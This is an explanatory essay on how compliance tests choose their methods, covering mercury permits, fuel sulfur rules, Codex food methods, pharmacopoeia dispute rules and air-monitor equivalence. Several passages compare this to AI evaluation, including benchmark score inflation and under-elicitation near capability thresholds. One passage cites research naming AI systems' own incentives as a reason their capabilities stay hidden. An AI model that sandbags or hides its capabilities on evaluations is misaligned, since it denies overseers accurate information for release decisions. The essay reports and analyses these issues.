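# Mandated reference methods versus free choice of test method in compliance measurement

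## What a compliance test involves and who chooses the method

Compliance measurement tests whether a product, discharge or activity stays within a legal limit. For example, a sewage works must keep the mercury in its outflow below a certain concentration, and a refinery must keep most of the sulfur out of its diesel. Someone takes a sample, tests it and compares the result with the limit. The regulated party (the firm or body that has to meet the limit) often does this itself or pays a laboratory to do it.

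The law may also let the regulated party help choose the test. Two sound methods can give different numbers for the same sample, so whoever picks the method can influence whether the sample passes. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where developers choose many of the tests that others use to judge their models.

### One decision, from limit to verdict

A factory that discharges wastewater containing mercury into an American river needs a federal permit. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes how the permit scheme works in a rule on test methods, *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES)* (2014).

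Before any limit exists, the factory tests its own wastewater and sends the results with its permit application. The permitting authority, a state agency or a regional office of the EPA, uses them to decide whether mercury needs a limit. If it does, the authority bases the limit on the state's water quality standards or on what treatment technology can achieve. Every permit requires samples to be "representative of the monitored activity", which still leaves room for judgement about when and where to collect them.

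For many pollutants, the EPA has approved several test methods, which the Code of Federal Regulations lists in tables under *Identification of test procedures*. The factory or its laboratory chooses among them unless the permit names one. For mercury, the options include two methods, published by the EPA in 2002 and 2007, that were several orders of magnitude more sensitive than the older ones. Some states had meanwhile set mercury criteria below what the older methods could detect. Suppose a permit allows 10 nanograms per litre, the water contains 50, and the chosen method cannot detect less than 200. The laboratory would truthfully report "not detected" for water at five times the limit.

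Turning an instrument reading into a reported result requires further decisions, such as how to calibrate, whether to correct for material lost in preparation, how to round, and what to report when the reading is very low. Some laws specify these choices. Under the US fuel rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a refiner records sulfur to the nearest whole part per million (ppm), and someone who tests ultra-low-sulfur diesel downstream of the refinery subtracts 2 ppm from the result. A gasoline sulfur reading below the method's published quantitation limit counts as equal to that limit, so a refiner cannot report zero by using an insensitive method.

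Someone must also choose the rule for deciding whether a result passes. Because no measurement is exact, a tester can accept a batch that is outside the specification or reject one that is within it, as Williams (2008) explains in *Principles of the EURACHEM/CITAC guide "Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment"*. Williams argues that nobody can reach a verdict near a limit without such a rule. Suppose the limit is 10 and the result is 10.4, give or take 0.6. The batch will pass if the regulator fails only results that lie wholly above the limit, but it will fail if the regulator passes only results that lie wholly below it.

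In the mercury case, the EPA regulated the choice of method. It had always expected applicants to use a sensitive enough method, rather than "masking the presence of a pollutant" with an insensitive one, and in 2014 it made this a requirement. Where the agency has approved more than one method, the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) now requires dischargers to use one that is "sufficiently sensitive", which broadly means able to measure the pollutant at or below the level that matters.

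### The terms of measurement

The international vocabulary of the field defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured" (JCGM, *2.3 measurand*). Barwick (2023) explains in *Terminology in Analytical Measurement* that a measurand is more than the name of a substance, so a tester would need to specify "the mass of mercury per litre of outflow" rather than just "mercury".

Bias is error that pushes results in the same direction each time. A laboratory that keeps finding 11 ppm of sulfur in fuel known to contain 10 ppm has a bias of plus 1 ppm. Precision is how closely repeated results agree. Readings of 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 are more precise than readings of 8, 10 and 12, although both sets average 10.

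The US fuel rules set separate limits for precision and bias because a method can meet one and fail the other. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifying criteria for alternative measurement procedures*, a laboratory seeking to use an alternative method for ultra-low-sulfur diesel must measure one batch at least 20 times over 20 days, and the standard deviation of its results (the usual measure of spread) may not exceed 0.72 ppm. It must also measure a sample of known sulfur content at least 10 times, and the average may differ from the known value by no more than 0.54 ppm.

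Measurement uncertainty is the range in which the true value plausibly lies, given everything that could have thrown the result off, as in "14 ppm, give or take 1". It tends to widen as the amount in question shrinks. The international body for food standards gives a rule of thumb for this in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Proposed Amendments to the Procedural Manual*. Horwitz derived it from about 3,000 trials in which different laboratories tested the same material. If C is the concentration as a fraction of the whole, the spread between laboratories, in percent of the value, is about

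2 × C^(−0.1505)

This comes to 2 percent for a pure substance, 16 percent at one part per million and 45 percent at one part per billion. Thompson later recommended a flat 22 percent for the lowest concentrations, which is still wide enough to matter for a result near a limit.

The detection limit is the lowest concentration that a laboratory can distinguish from zero. The EPA's *Method Detection Limit* calls for 99 percent confidence that the result differs from that of a blank, a sample without the substance in it. A common convention, which the Codex Alimentarius Commission cites, sets the limit at the average blank reading plus three standard deviations. The minimum level, which is higher, is the lowest concentration that a method can reliably quantify, and the corresponding convention uses six or ten standard deviations. If blanks in a mercury test average zero with a standard deviation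 of 1 nanogram per litre, the detection limit is 3 nanograms per litre and the minimum level, using ten standard deviations, is 10. A reading of 5 then shows that mercury is present, but the amount can't be reliably quantified.

These floors are also partly a matter of choice, because the EPA recognises several ways to set a minimum level. A laboratory may take the published level, use its own lowest acceptable calibration point, or multiply a detection limit by a factor. Two laboratories running the same method can therefore have different minimum levels.

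### Independent quantities and method-defined quantities

The amount of mercury in a bottle of water is an independent quantity because it is the same whatever method the analyst uses. A method that finds only half of the mercury is therefore wrong. Other quantities are method-defined, meaning that they exist only as the result of a stated procedure.

Barwick gives the example of lead in toy paint. A European toy safety standard limits how much lead comes out of the paint under a set treatment, and that amount depends on the solvent, time and temperature. "Extractable lead" therefore has no true value independent of the procedure. A different solvent would probably give a different result, but neither result would be wrong, because the two tests measure different things.

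Such quantities are common. CCQM (2019), a review by the international committee that oversees standards for chemical measurement, uses a definition under which only results from the same procedure are comparable. Its examples include hardness, pH and the moisture in grain. National oven-drying methods for grain vary widely in their steps and results, and each country's authorities fix by law which method counts, so the same load of wheat can have different lawful moisture contents in two countries. The standard Kjeldahl test for protein in food measures nitrogen, and the analyst multiplies the result by an agreed factor for the type of food. If the committee in charge revises the factor, the reported protein content changes even though the food is the same. A car's fuel use is another example, since a figure in litres per 100 kilometres means little without a specified test cycle, the sequence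 of speeds and conditions under which the car runs.

A laboratory can check a method for measuring an independent quantity by preparing a sample with a known content and seeing whether the method finds it. The US fuel rules use this check for sulfur, which they class as an "absolute" parameter. A method-defined quantity has no known true value to compare with, so under the Code of Federal Regulations, laboratories compare an alternative method with a named "referee" procedure and use an equation to correct any consistent difference. Accuracy here means only agreement with the referee procedure. For the same reason, the Codex Alimentarius Commission specifies one method for each of its method-defined food limits.

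The boundary between the two categories is not sharp. Benzene is a single well-defined molecule, and the amount in a litre of gasoline does not depend on how it is measured. Yet the fuel rules class benzene as method-defined, along with everything else except sulfur, on the ground that no reference sample exists for checking accuracy. The legal category therefore depends on which reference samples are available as well as on the kind of quantity being measured. Redefining a quantity can also change its category. The CCQM suggests replacing "protein by Kjeldahl" with "amount of nitrogen", which is much easier to define, though the buyer of the food cares about protein.

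### Method shopping and fraud

Method shopping means choosing a test method, or a setting within one, because it gives the regulated party a more favourable result. Each result may still be real, in that the laboratory did what it reported and anyone who repeated the test would get much the same number.

California's cannabis market is an example of what The Analytical Scientist, a trade magazine, called "lab shopping". Laboratories had to test for 66 pesticides, and for 21 of them any detectable amount failed the batch. The only analytical requirement for those 21 was that the laboratory be able to quantify them above 100 parts per billion. A laboratory that developed a more sensitive method would catch traces that its competitors missed, which would protect the public better but fail more of its clients' batches. A grower could take the batch to a less sensitive competitor without lying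 about anything.

Fraud requires deception, but not necessarily an invented number. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) recounts the diesel emissions scandal, in which cars contained software that could detect an emissions test and switch temporarily to a low-emissions mode. The instruments gave true readings, but the manufacturer committed fraud by hiding from the tester that the cars behaved differently on the road.

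Method shopping is harder to prove, because outsiders can see which method a firm chose but can seldom tell why. A laboratory may use an old method only because it already owns the equipment.

### Which way the incentive points

A discharger wants a low reading, while a firm that advertises efficient cars wants a high figure for distance per litre. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that, in tests of AI, a firm's incentive to influence a test grows with the stakes attached to the score and with how open the design is to private influence. The same reasoning applies to compliance tests.

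The same firm can even benefit from a low reading of a quantity at one time and a high reading of it at another. Around 2018 the European Union was replacing its old laboratory test for cars, the NEDC, with a new one, the WLTP. Under the old test, carmakers typically declared carbon dioxide values about 4 percent below the measured ones. BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels* reported figures from the European Commission's research centre showing that values declared under the new test averaged 4.5 percent above the measured ones. The campaign group Transport & Environment attributed this to the next round of limits. The Commission had proposed to define the 2025 target as a 15 percent cut from each carmaker's 2021 emissions under the new test, so a high reading in 2021 would make the later target easier to meet. An overstatement of 4.5 percent would shrink the real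 cut to about 11 percent.

Part of this was lawful. *Fake emissions tests cheat consumers and the environment* (2018), by the Climate Change Committee, which advises the British government, notes that the rules let manufacturers declare a fuel consumption value slightly above the measured one. It also reports evidence that some tests used depleted batteries, disabled stop-start systems and inefficient gears, practices that come closer to deception. Volkswagen and PSA, the maker of Peugeot and Citroën, denied wrongdoing, according to AFP's *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (2018). Commission officials suggested basing future targets on measured values instead of declared ones.

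AI developers face both incentives. In advertisements, they want a high score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the "results were fudged a little bit" for the company's Llama 4 models, with different models used for different benchmarks. Each score may have been genuine, but readers would have attributed them all to one model.

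A low score is convenient for a developer whose model is near a capability threshold, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as a level of ability that would pose severe risk and so require new safeguards. Most company policies compare test results with such thresholds to see whether a model has crossed one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments partly rely on these tests for highly consequential decisions about releasing models. A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything, by putting little effort into elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance. *The Elicitation Game* names the incentives of developers, and of AI systems themselves, as a possible reason why capabilities stay hidden. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies do under-elicit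 and so underestimate what their models can do. Its criticism concerns how much effort companies make, and weak effort can result from haste as easily as from strategy.

### Three ways to assign the choice

Lawmakers can prescribe one reference method, whose result counts even if other methods give different results. They can accept any method that meets performance criteria, such as a maximum spread or a detection limit. Or they can let the tested party choose its own method and require it to justify the choice. A single set of rules may combine these approaches. The US fuel rules name one procedure for measuring lead in gasoline, but accept any procedure for measuring sulfur that passes the qualifying tests.

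## The case for prescribing one method

At a 2001 meeting of the committee that advises the Codex Alimentarius Commission on how laboratories should test food, the American delegation argued for keeping one named method for disputes. Many delegations wanted the committee to set numerical criteria and accept any method that met them. The Americans agreed to this for everyday testing, according to the Commission's *Criteria for Evaluating Acceptable Methods of Analysis for Codex Purposes*, but argued that named methods were necessary "to eliminate method selection bias in dispute situations". Without them, the Americans said, lawyers would end up interpreting the differences between results, and would not do so on scientific grounds.

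Suppose the limit for a contaminant in nuts is 10 micrograms per kilogram. The exporter's laboratory finds 9 and the importing country's laboratory finds 11, each using a sound method. By the time they argue about it, each side knows which method favours it, and a court would have to choose between the two. If the rules had named a method before the nuts left port, neither side could have picked it for its result. This argument holds even if the named method isn't the more accurate one, as long as it was chosen before anyone knew which side it would favour.

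The committee compromised, keeping reference methods for disputes and applying the criteria to the alternatives. Some delegations said that disputes also arise from inadequate sampling, and two laboratories can indeed follow the same method and still disagree because they tested nuts from different sacks. The observer from OIV, the intergovernmental wine body, blamed differences in legal practice more than analysis. A reference method removes only one source of disagreement, but it is the one a party can most easily exploit after the fact.

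### Three legal forms

The strictest rules accept only one method. For example, a carmaker whose model does badly on the official test cycle cannot submit figures from a gentler route. The Codex Alimentarius Commission also requires a single method for quantities that are defined by how they are measured. It reasons that the result is "intimately linked to the method", so it makes no sense to set a limit separately from the method.

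Leprêtre (2026) reports that the committee met this problem again in 2026. A draft standard for omega-3 oils made by microbes needed a limit on "moisture and volatile matter", and the two candidate methods used ovens at 103°C and 130°C. The hotter oven can drive more out of the same oil. The methods committee told the committee drafting the standard that it could set a separate limit for each temperature or choose one method. It did not offer a single limit with a free choice between the methods.

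A milder rule lets laboratories use other methods day to day but makes one method decisive in a dispute. Medicines regulation in Europe and the United States works this way.

Laboratories can also calibrate other methods against the prescribed one. Suppose a food factory measures salt with a fast instrument. It tests the same samples with the instrument and the reference method, and the instrument reads 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 percent where the reference method reads 2.0, 4.0 and 6.0. The instrument reads 5 percent too high, so the factory divides its future readings by 1.05. It can then keep using the fast instrument and get results comparable with everyone else's. However, any bias in the reference method passes into every method calibrated against it.

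### The four Codex types

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sorts its methods into four types. The definitions and examples below come from its *Comprehensive guidance for the process of submission, consideration and endorsement of methods*, and all four examples concern salt or the chlorine in it.

| Type | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, defining method | The only method that can establish the accepted value | Salt in brine, from the brine's density |
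| II, reference method | Recommended for disputes and for calibration | Halides (such as chloride), from an electrical potential |
| III, alternative approved method | Acceptable for control, inspection and regulation | Chloride, by the Mohr or Volhard method |
| IV, tentative method | In traditional use or newly introduced, without enough data for approval | Chlorine, by X-ray fluorescence |

The density method is Type I because anything else dissolved in the brine also changes its density, so "salt by density" is defined by the method. The amount of chloride doesn't depend on the method used to measure it. The Mohr and Volhard methods both bind chloride with silver and use a colour change to show when the reaction is complete, while the Type II method measures a voltage. All three measure the same quantity and their results should agree, so Codex can approve several methods and name one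 as the reference.

If a limit has a Type I method, Codex lists no Type II or III method beside it. It lists a Type III method only if it also lists a Type II method. So wherever Codex approves a choice of methods, it has also named one to settle disputes.

The labels have consequences, and countries argue over them. At the 2026 session, several Latin American countries said the method for measuring protein in quinoa, then Type IV, was robust enough to be classed as Type I and so used in official controls. The committee kept it at Type IV, and Peru recorded a reservation. Leprêtre explains that ISO, the international standards body, had agreed to extend a different cereal method to quinoa, and that Hungary had offered to organise the trials. The committee saw a risk that promoting the old method could make it harder to replace once the trials were done.

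### Medicines: which result counts

A pharmacopoeia is an official book of quality standards for medicines. Its entry for each medicine, called a monograph, sets limits on properties such as strength and purity and gives methods for testing them.

The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines (EDQM), which is responsible for the European Pharmacopoeia, explains that the pharmacopoeia's standards are based on its official methods. A manufacturer may use an alternative if the competent authority agrees, but the alternative must allow "an unequivocal decision" on whether the medicine would pass by the official method. If there is doubt or dispute, the official methods are "alone authoritative". EDQM reports that in 2023 the European Pharmacopoeia Commission adopted a chapter on how to demonstrate that an alternative is comparable. The need for prior agreement seems to be unique to Europe.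 Contributors to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Regulatory Sourcebook* (2020) knew of no other pharmacopoeia or regulator that required it.

The American rule is similar. Section 6.30 of the United States Pharmacopeia's *General Notices and Requirements*, in the edition that took effect in May 2015, allows alternative methods that offer some advantage, such as better accuracy or easier automation. The manufacturer must validate an alternative method by showing that it is suitable for its purpose, and must also show that it gives equivalent or better results. But only results from the pharmacopoeia's own methods "are conclusive".

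USP has revised the General Notices since then, but the rule on disputes probably still stands. USP's *Quality standards and regulatory predictability* (2026) describes section 6.30 as still permitting validated alternatives but does not mention disputes. A later proposal to revise USP's *General Notices and Requirements*, which starts from the version official in August 2025, lists substantive changes to two other sections and none to 6.30. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the standards, has its own policy to the same effect. Its *CPG Sec. 420.400 Performance of Tests for Compendial Requirements on Compendial Products* (1980), which the agency still lists as final, makes the pharmacopoeial method the "referee test" in any dispute over whether a medicine meets the standard.

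In a hypothetical case, a monograph requires tablets to contain 95.0 to 105.0 percent of the labeled dose. The official method dissolves the tablets and separates the ingredients by liquid chromatography, which is slow. The manufacturer instead shines infrared light on the tablets, having shown that the two methods agree on average to within one percentage point. One batch measures 95.4 percent by the infrared method, and the manufacturer releases it. The FDA later tests tablets from the same batch by the official method and gets 94.6 percent.

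The manufacturer was free to use its own method, because FDA policy allows a scientifically sound alternative for releasing batches unless the firm has committed itself to the official one, for example in its application to sell the drug. But now that there is a dispute, the official method's result of 94.6 percent decides the matter, and the batch fails. Rounding doesn't change this, because USP rounds results to the same number of decimal places as the limit. American law then treats the medicine as adulterated unless the label plainly states how it differs from the standard. The official method's result would also prevail in Europe.

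Proving that its infrared method is more accurate would not help the manufacturer. Showing that the tablets contained 95.4 percent when they left the factory and have weakened since would not help either, because the standard applies from production to expiration, as USP points out.

The validation was also sound. Two methods that agree to within a point will sometimes disagree about whether a batch passes when it is within a point of the limit. A prudent manufacturer allows for this by setting a stricter limit for itself, for example by releasing only batches that reach 96.0 percent by the infrared method. The FDA says manufacturers' own specifications are typically identical to the official ones or stricter.

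A dispute rule can discourage method shopping without banning other methods, because a lenient in-house method gains the manufacturer little if the authority can retest the product and overrule the manufacturer's result. This deterrent depends on how much retesting is done. USP leaves the frequency of testing to manufacturers, buyers and regulators, and a lenient method that passes a bad batch causes no dispute unless somebody else tests that batch.

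Prescribing one method also constrains the regulator. If an inspector's quick screening test fails a good batch, the manufacturer can point to the official method, and the inspector cannot look for a third method that gives the result he wanted.

### Testing the four main arguments

Supporters of prescribed methods usually argue that they make results comparable, regulation predictable and enforcement cheap. They also argue that compliance with a limit should be measured using the method that produced the data used to set it.

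Studies of microplastics in salt show how hard it is to compare results without a common method. South Korea told the 2026 Codex session that several studies had found microplastics in commercial food-grade salt, but that their results were hard to compare because the researchers had prepared samples differently, counted particles down to different sizes and used different techniques. A researcher who counts only large particles will find fewer in the same salt, so no one could use these studies to rank producers fairly. Korea noted that any future consideration of microplastics in food would need comparable data. The committee replied that it could not consider methods because Codex had no microplastics limit yet. This is somewhat circular, since regulators need comparable data to set a sensible limit, but Codex procedure requires the limit before the method. It suggests that a common method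 can be useful even before a limit exists.

The comparability argument is much weaker for quantities defined independently of the method. If two methods both accurately measure all the chloride in a food, their results are already comparable, and requiring everyone to use one of them adds little. Even a pharmacopoeia doesn't always require a single test. USP monographs can contain several dissolution tests, which check how a tablet releases its drug, because manufacturers make their tablets differently. Two brands of the same medicine may therefore pass different official tests.

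Results also tend to be comparable only within one jurisdiction. The European and American pharmacopoeias each make their own methods decisive, so a medicine sold in both markets can have two reference methods. The two pharmacopoeias have harmonised some chapters and treat those texts as interchangeable, but in a dispute only the American method is conclusive for the American standard. An older edition of USP's *Testing Practices and Procedures* already contained this rule.

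Past FDA practice gives the predictability argument some support. Drug companies often want to use tests from the British, European or Japanese pharmacopoeias in their American applications. Before 2007, FDA assessors gave them conflicting advice, according to the FDA's *Acceptability of Standards from Alternative Compendia (BP/EP/JP)* (2007). Some required the American standards, while others accepted foreign ones so long as the American monographs remained official. The agency decided to accept a foreign standard if it is equivalent to the American one or better. The applicant must justify its choice and acknowledge the American standard as official.

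USP defines regulatory predictability as the clarity and consistency that public standards give manufacturers and regulators, and says that companies using its methods can expect fewer questions and a lower risk of delay. USP publishes these methods, so it has an interest in making that claim. The FDA's experience supports a narrower claim, because the companies had lacked a settled answer about which standard prevails, and the FDA could supply that without making anyone use the American method every day.

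The best statement of the cost argument is USP's letter *Revocation of Methods of Analysis Regulation* (2022). The FDA was proposing to drop an old rule under which it used certain published methods when a regulation named none. USP did not object to removing unnecessary rules, but urged the agency to keep up-to-date public methods among those it prefers. A laboratory that uses a validated public method only has to verify that the method works under its own conditions. If twenty firms each used a private method, each would have to validate its own, and a regulator would have to review all twenty validations. USP warned that methods without proper validation could lead to a "lack of uniformity".

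The letter gives no figures for the savings, and prescribing one method only shifts some of the cost. A firm that already has a good method may have to buy other equipment to run the official one. When a USP test calls for a USP Reference Standard, a physical sample used for comparison, only results obtained with that sample are conclusive, so anyone who wants a conclusive result needs a sample from USP.

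USP's best-known cautionary example also supports prescribing one method less than it first appears to. In 2020, a wave of recalls followed reports by Valisure, then an online pharmacy, that its tests had found possible carcinogens in common medicines. USP's *Unvalidated methods for medicine quality testing lead to misleading results* describes how FDA researchers repeated Valisure's process on samples of acid blockers, a group of stomach medicines. The process heated the samples until they left "charred remains", and the heat itself produced nitrosamines, the impurities the test was meant to detect. A different technique, liquid chromatography with high-resolution mass spectrometry, found much lower levels in the same samples.

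USP concludes that laboratories should use its monographs when they test medicines for quality. But the error came from using a method that was unsuitable for those medicines, and a rule accepting any properly validated method would also have excluded it. The researchers also exposed the error by trying a second method. If everyone had used the same flawed method, the results would have been consistent but wrong.

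The last of the four arguments, and seemingly the hardest to answer, is that a limit depends on the method used to collect the data behind it. Suppose a committee surveys careful producers to find out how low they can keep a contaminant, using a method that recovers only 80 percent of it. The producers' readings go up to 10 units, so the committee sets the limit at 10. Years later, a laboratory develops a method that recovers all of the contaminant. A product that would have read 10 under the old method now reads 12.5 and fails, even though it is made with the same care. The new method has in effect tightened the limit without the committee deciding to do so.

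USP says that its acceptance criteria already allow for analytical error, unavoidable variation in manufacturing and some deterioration. A pharmacopoeial range such as 95.0 to 105.0 percent therefore also depends partly on how precisely the people who set it expected laboratories to measure.

Whether this is a reason to keep the old method depends on the limit's purpose. If the committee wanted to hold everyone to the standard of careful producers, it should keep the old method or raise the limit to 12.5 when it adopts the new one. If the limit is the most that people can safely eat, food with 12.5 units has been passing under the old method when only 10 are safe, and keeping that method would continue the mistake. For method-defined quantities, however, a new method needs its own limit. When Codex replaces a Type I method, it sets a date for the change, so everyone at least knows when the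 old numbers stop counting.

### "On often arbitrary grounds"

Critics of reference methods can quote Codex itself. A text that its methods committee put forward in 2001 says that when several methods for the same quantity were up for endorsement, the committee selected one as Type II "on often arbitrary grounds" and treated the rest as Type III. Delegations at the same session heard that there was no scientific need for Type II methods. It is fair to ask why a result should prevail when the choice of its method may have been arbitrary.

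But a convention can be useful without being the best available option. Drivers all need to know which side of the road to use, but it makes little difference which side a country picks. Similarly, even a reference method chosen almost at random prevents each side in a dispute from choosing its own. The Americans could therefore be right that the law needed Type II methods, even if science had no use for them.

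The reply works best when the candidate methods agree. Codex expects this of its Type III methods, which should lead to equivalent decisions about whether a food complies. If they do, picking one arbitrarily harms nobody, but disputes over methods should then be rare. A reference method is needed most when the methods disagree, and an arbitrary choice is hardest to defend then because it also arbitrarily sets how strict the law is. In the dispute over the nuts, the methods gave 9 and 11 against a limit of 10, so the shipment would be let in under the first method and kept out under the second.

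Codex now gives its committee criteria for choosing a method. The committee should prefer a method validated for the exact food in question. For copper in infant formula, for example, it should prefer a test validated for infant formula to one validated only for milk powder. It should also favour methods that are more selective for the target substance, that give more consistent results where this matters, or that have been validated against a certified reference material, which is a sample with a known content. The method must also be practical in an ordinary laboratory. The committee may depart from these criteria, for example on economic or safety grounds, but must justify doing so. The criteria make the choice less arbitrary, but two of them can still lead to different methods, and Codex gives no formula for weighing them.

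Even a well-chosen method can miss something its designers did not expect. A manufacturer that changes its process may introduce an impurity that the official test for the old product cannot detect, and the new product would pass if only the official result counted. For many drug substances, a separate USP rule requires the manufacturer to state in the labelling the identity and amount of any impurity it knows about that the monograph's chromatographic test misses. If such an impurity makes up 0.1 percent or more of the substance and is not declared, the substance breaches the standard even though the official test cannot detect the impurity.

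## The case for any method that meets performance criteria

A law can also state how good a measurement must be and leave the technique open. For food testing, it might accept any method that finds at least 80 percent of the contaminant in a sample, gives similar results in different laboratories and can detect the contaminant at a tenth of the legal limit. A laboratory could then use a method invented after the law took effect. Supporters expect this to make testing cheaper and let it improve without a change in the law. The water-permit rule that a method be "sufficiently sensitive" is a simple requirement of this kind, although dischargers must still choose from a list of approved methods.

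### How Codex came to accept criteria

The British delegation, working with other countries, brought the proposal to the 2001 session of the Codex methods committee. The delegation wanted more flexibility in choosing methods, on a rational and scientific basis. Many delegations agreed, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission. Japan supported the principle but worried about how countries would apply it, and wanted guidance for laboratories as well as committees.

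The main disagreement was over Type II methods, which Codex names for disputes. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Proposed Draft Amendments to the Procedural Manual* had earlier put the words "II and" in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not yet settled. Sweden, speaking for the European Union's members, asked the committee to remove the brackets so that criteria would cover both Types II and III. Supporters said this wider scope would let laboratories use more modern methods. The United States wanted to keep named methods for disputes, and the committee compromised by applying the criteria only to Type III.

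The compromise ended when the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Amendments to the Procedural Manual* extended the criteria to Type II methods. A committee that writes a food standard can now recommend a method and ask the methods committee to convert it into criteria, which then replace the method in the standard. The standard may then name no method, and so lack the tie-breaker that the Americans wanted to keep.

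Under the current position, set out in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Criteria Approaches for Methods Which Use a 'Sum of Components'*, criteria can apply to fully validated Type II and III methods, except for techniques such as PCR, which copies DNA, and ELISA, which uses antibodies. Criteria cannot apply to Type I methods, which define the quantity they measure. Leprêtre reports that the committee was still considering numerical criteria alongside named methods at its 2026 session.

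### Judging a method by its numbers

Codex can calculate most of its criteria from the legal limit. For the spread between laboratories, in percent, it uses Horwitz's equation, 2 × C^(−0.1505), where C is the concentration as a mass fraction. When C is 0.01 (1 percent), the expected spread is 4 percent. Each hundredfold dilution doubles the spread, so it is 16 percent at one part per million, which is 10,000 times more dilute.

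The equation has no term for the technique, the food or the substance, and in 2001 the Codex Alimentarius Commission described the curve as independent of all three. This suits a rule meant to be neutral between techniques. An assessor judges a particular method by dividing the spread seen in a trial by the spread the equation predicts. This ratio, called the HorRat, falls between 0.5 and 2 in acceptable trials. Codex now requires a value of 2 or less for limits of at least 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. For lower limits, the spread must stay below 44 percent, whatever the concentration.

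Suppose the limit for a contaminant is 1 milligram per kilogram, which is one part per million, and a company has invented a new way to measure it. Several laboratories try the method on the same food, and their results have a spread of 24 percent. The HorRat is 24 divided by 16, or 1.5, so the method passes. With a spread of 40 percent, the HorRat would be 2.5 and the method would fail. It must also meet the other criteria:

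| Property | Codex criterion for a limit of 1 mg/kg | Invented method |
|---|---|---|
| Working range | Must cover 0.52 to 1.48 mg/kg | 0.2 to 5 mg/kg |
| Detection limit | At most 0.1 mg/kg | 0.05 mg/kg |
| Lowest quantifiable amount | At most 0.2 mg/kg | 0.15 mg/kg |
| Spread between laboratories | At most 32% (HorRat of 2) | 24% (HorRat of 1.5) |
| Recovery (share of the contaminant found) | 80 to 110% | 92% |

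Any method that meets the criteria qualifies, whether it relies on a colour change or a mass spectrometer. But two qualifying methods can still give different results. Suppose the limit is 1 milligram per kilogram and a food contains 1.1. A method that recovers 80 percent will read 0.88 on average and the food will pass, while one that recovers 110 percent will read 1.21 and the food will fail. Unless the law makes laboratories correct for recovery, a producer can lawfully choose the method with the lower reading. The differences can be larger at very low concentrations. At 1 microgram per kilogram, Codex accepts recoveries from 40 to 120 percent, so one acceptable method could read three times as high as another. Criteria therefore reduce the scope for method shopping but do not eliminate it, and tighter criteria reduce it further.

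Horwitz's curve also describes what laboratories have achieved. A spread of 32 percent may be normal at one part per million but still too wide for a limit that protects people from a serious poison.

The formulas are harder to apply when a limit covers several substances together. The shellfish standard, for example, limits the total of 12 forms of the toxin saxitoxin, each weighted by how poisonous it is. The simplest approach is to divide the limit by the number of substances. If four substances share a limit of 20 micrograms per kilogram, each gets 5, and the method must detect each one at a fifth of that, or 1 microgram per kilogram. Codex warns that this can be far too strict to be practical when the list of substances is long and most are rarely present. It has no general formula for such limits and advises committees to decide case by case. For shellfish, it still needed named methods,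 because it derived the criteria from the performance of methods it had already approved.

### Why method-defined quantities still need a named method

Performance criteria do not work when the method itself defines the quantity being measured. Codex considered oven temperatures of 103°C and 130°C for measuring "moisture and volatile matter" in oil. Laboratories that all used the same temperature might agree almost perfectly, so both methods would easily meet a limit on spread, yet the two could give different results for the same oil. A recovery criterion could not distinguish between them either, because the true amount of "volatile matter" is undefined until someone sets the temperature.

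Section 1090.1360 of the US fuel rules, reproduced by J. J. Keller Compliance Network (2024), lets laboratories use any procedure that meets the specified criteria. To meet them, a laboratory must compare its results with a referee procedure for "method-defined" parameters, such as the vapour pressure of gasoline, but not for sulfur, the one "absolute" parameter. A criterion for a method-defined quantity therefore amounts to a required level of agreement with a named method.

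Even for sulfur, using an alternative method takes extra work. Any laboratory may use the referee procedure without qualifying tests, but to use another procedure it must normally do those tests itself. If a single company developed the alternative, the EPA must also approve it in advance. Methods from recognised standards bodies face lighter requirements.

### How an air monitor qualifies as equivalent

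Fine particles (PM2.5) are airborne particles up to about 2.5 micrometres across. American rules define PM2.5 partly by how it is measured, so here too an alternative has to agree with a reference method. The reference sampler draws air through a filter for 24 hours, and a laboratory weighs the filter before and after. Many newer monitors report automatically every hour. Some estimate the mass of particles from how much light the particles scatter. Others collect particles and measure how much they weaken a beam of beta radiation.

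A manufacturer that wants the EPA to designate such a monitor as equivalent must follow the test procedure in eCFR's *Ambient Air Monitoring Reference and Equivalent Methods* (2026). It places three reference samplers and three of its own monitors no more than 4 metres apart. It does this in four parts of the country with different air: California's Los Angeles basin or Central Valley, a cold and dusty western city, a midwestern city, and a humid city in the Northeast or mid-Atlantic. The Californian site needs both a summer and a winter test, which makes five campaigns. Each must produce at least 23 valid days of data, or at least 115 in all. The manufacturer may collect more, but it must submit every valid day, so it can't leave out unfavourable results.

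For each day, the manufacturer averages the reference readings and the new monitor's readings. It then plots one against the other for each site and fits a straight line:

new monitor = intercept + slope × reference

The slope measures error that grows with the amount of pollution, and it must be between 0.90 and 1.10. The intercept measures constant error. Its limits depend on the slope, and for a slope of 1 they are −2.0 and +1.85 micrograms per cubic metre. The manufacturer also calculates the correlation, which shows how closely the daily points follow the line. The minimum correlation is between 0.93 and 0.95, depending on how much the pollution varied. Correlation alone would not be enough, because a monitor that always read 20 percent too high would have a perfect correlation of 1.

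These margins can allow large errors near a legal limit. A monitor with a slope of 1.00 and an intercept of 1.8 passes. When the reference sampler reads 35, the American daily limit, this monitor reads 36.8, an error of 5 percent. At the annual limit of 9, it reads 10.8, an error of 20 percent. A constant error is a larger percentage of a lower limit, and the EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 in 2024.

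A sampler that closely copies the reference design needs only ten valid sets of measurements at one site, but the slope of its readings against the reference method's must be within 0.05 of 1 and the intercept within 1 microgram of zero. An unfamiliar technique needs much more evidence, but the limits on its error are looser.

### Do approved monitors agree with the reference method?

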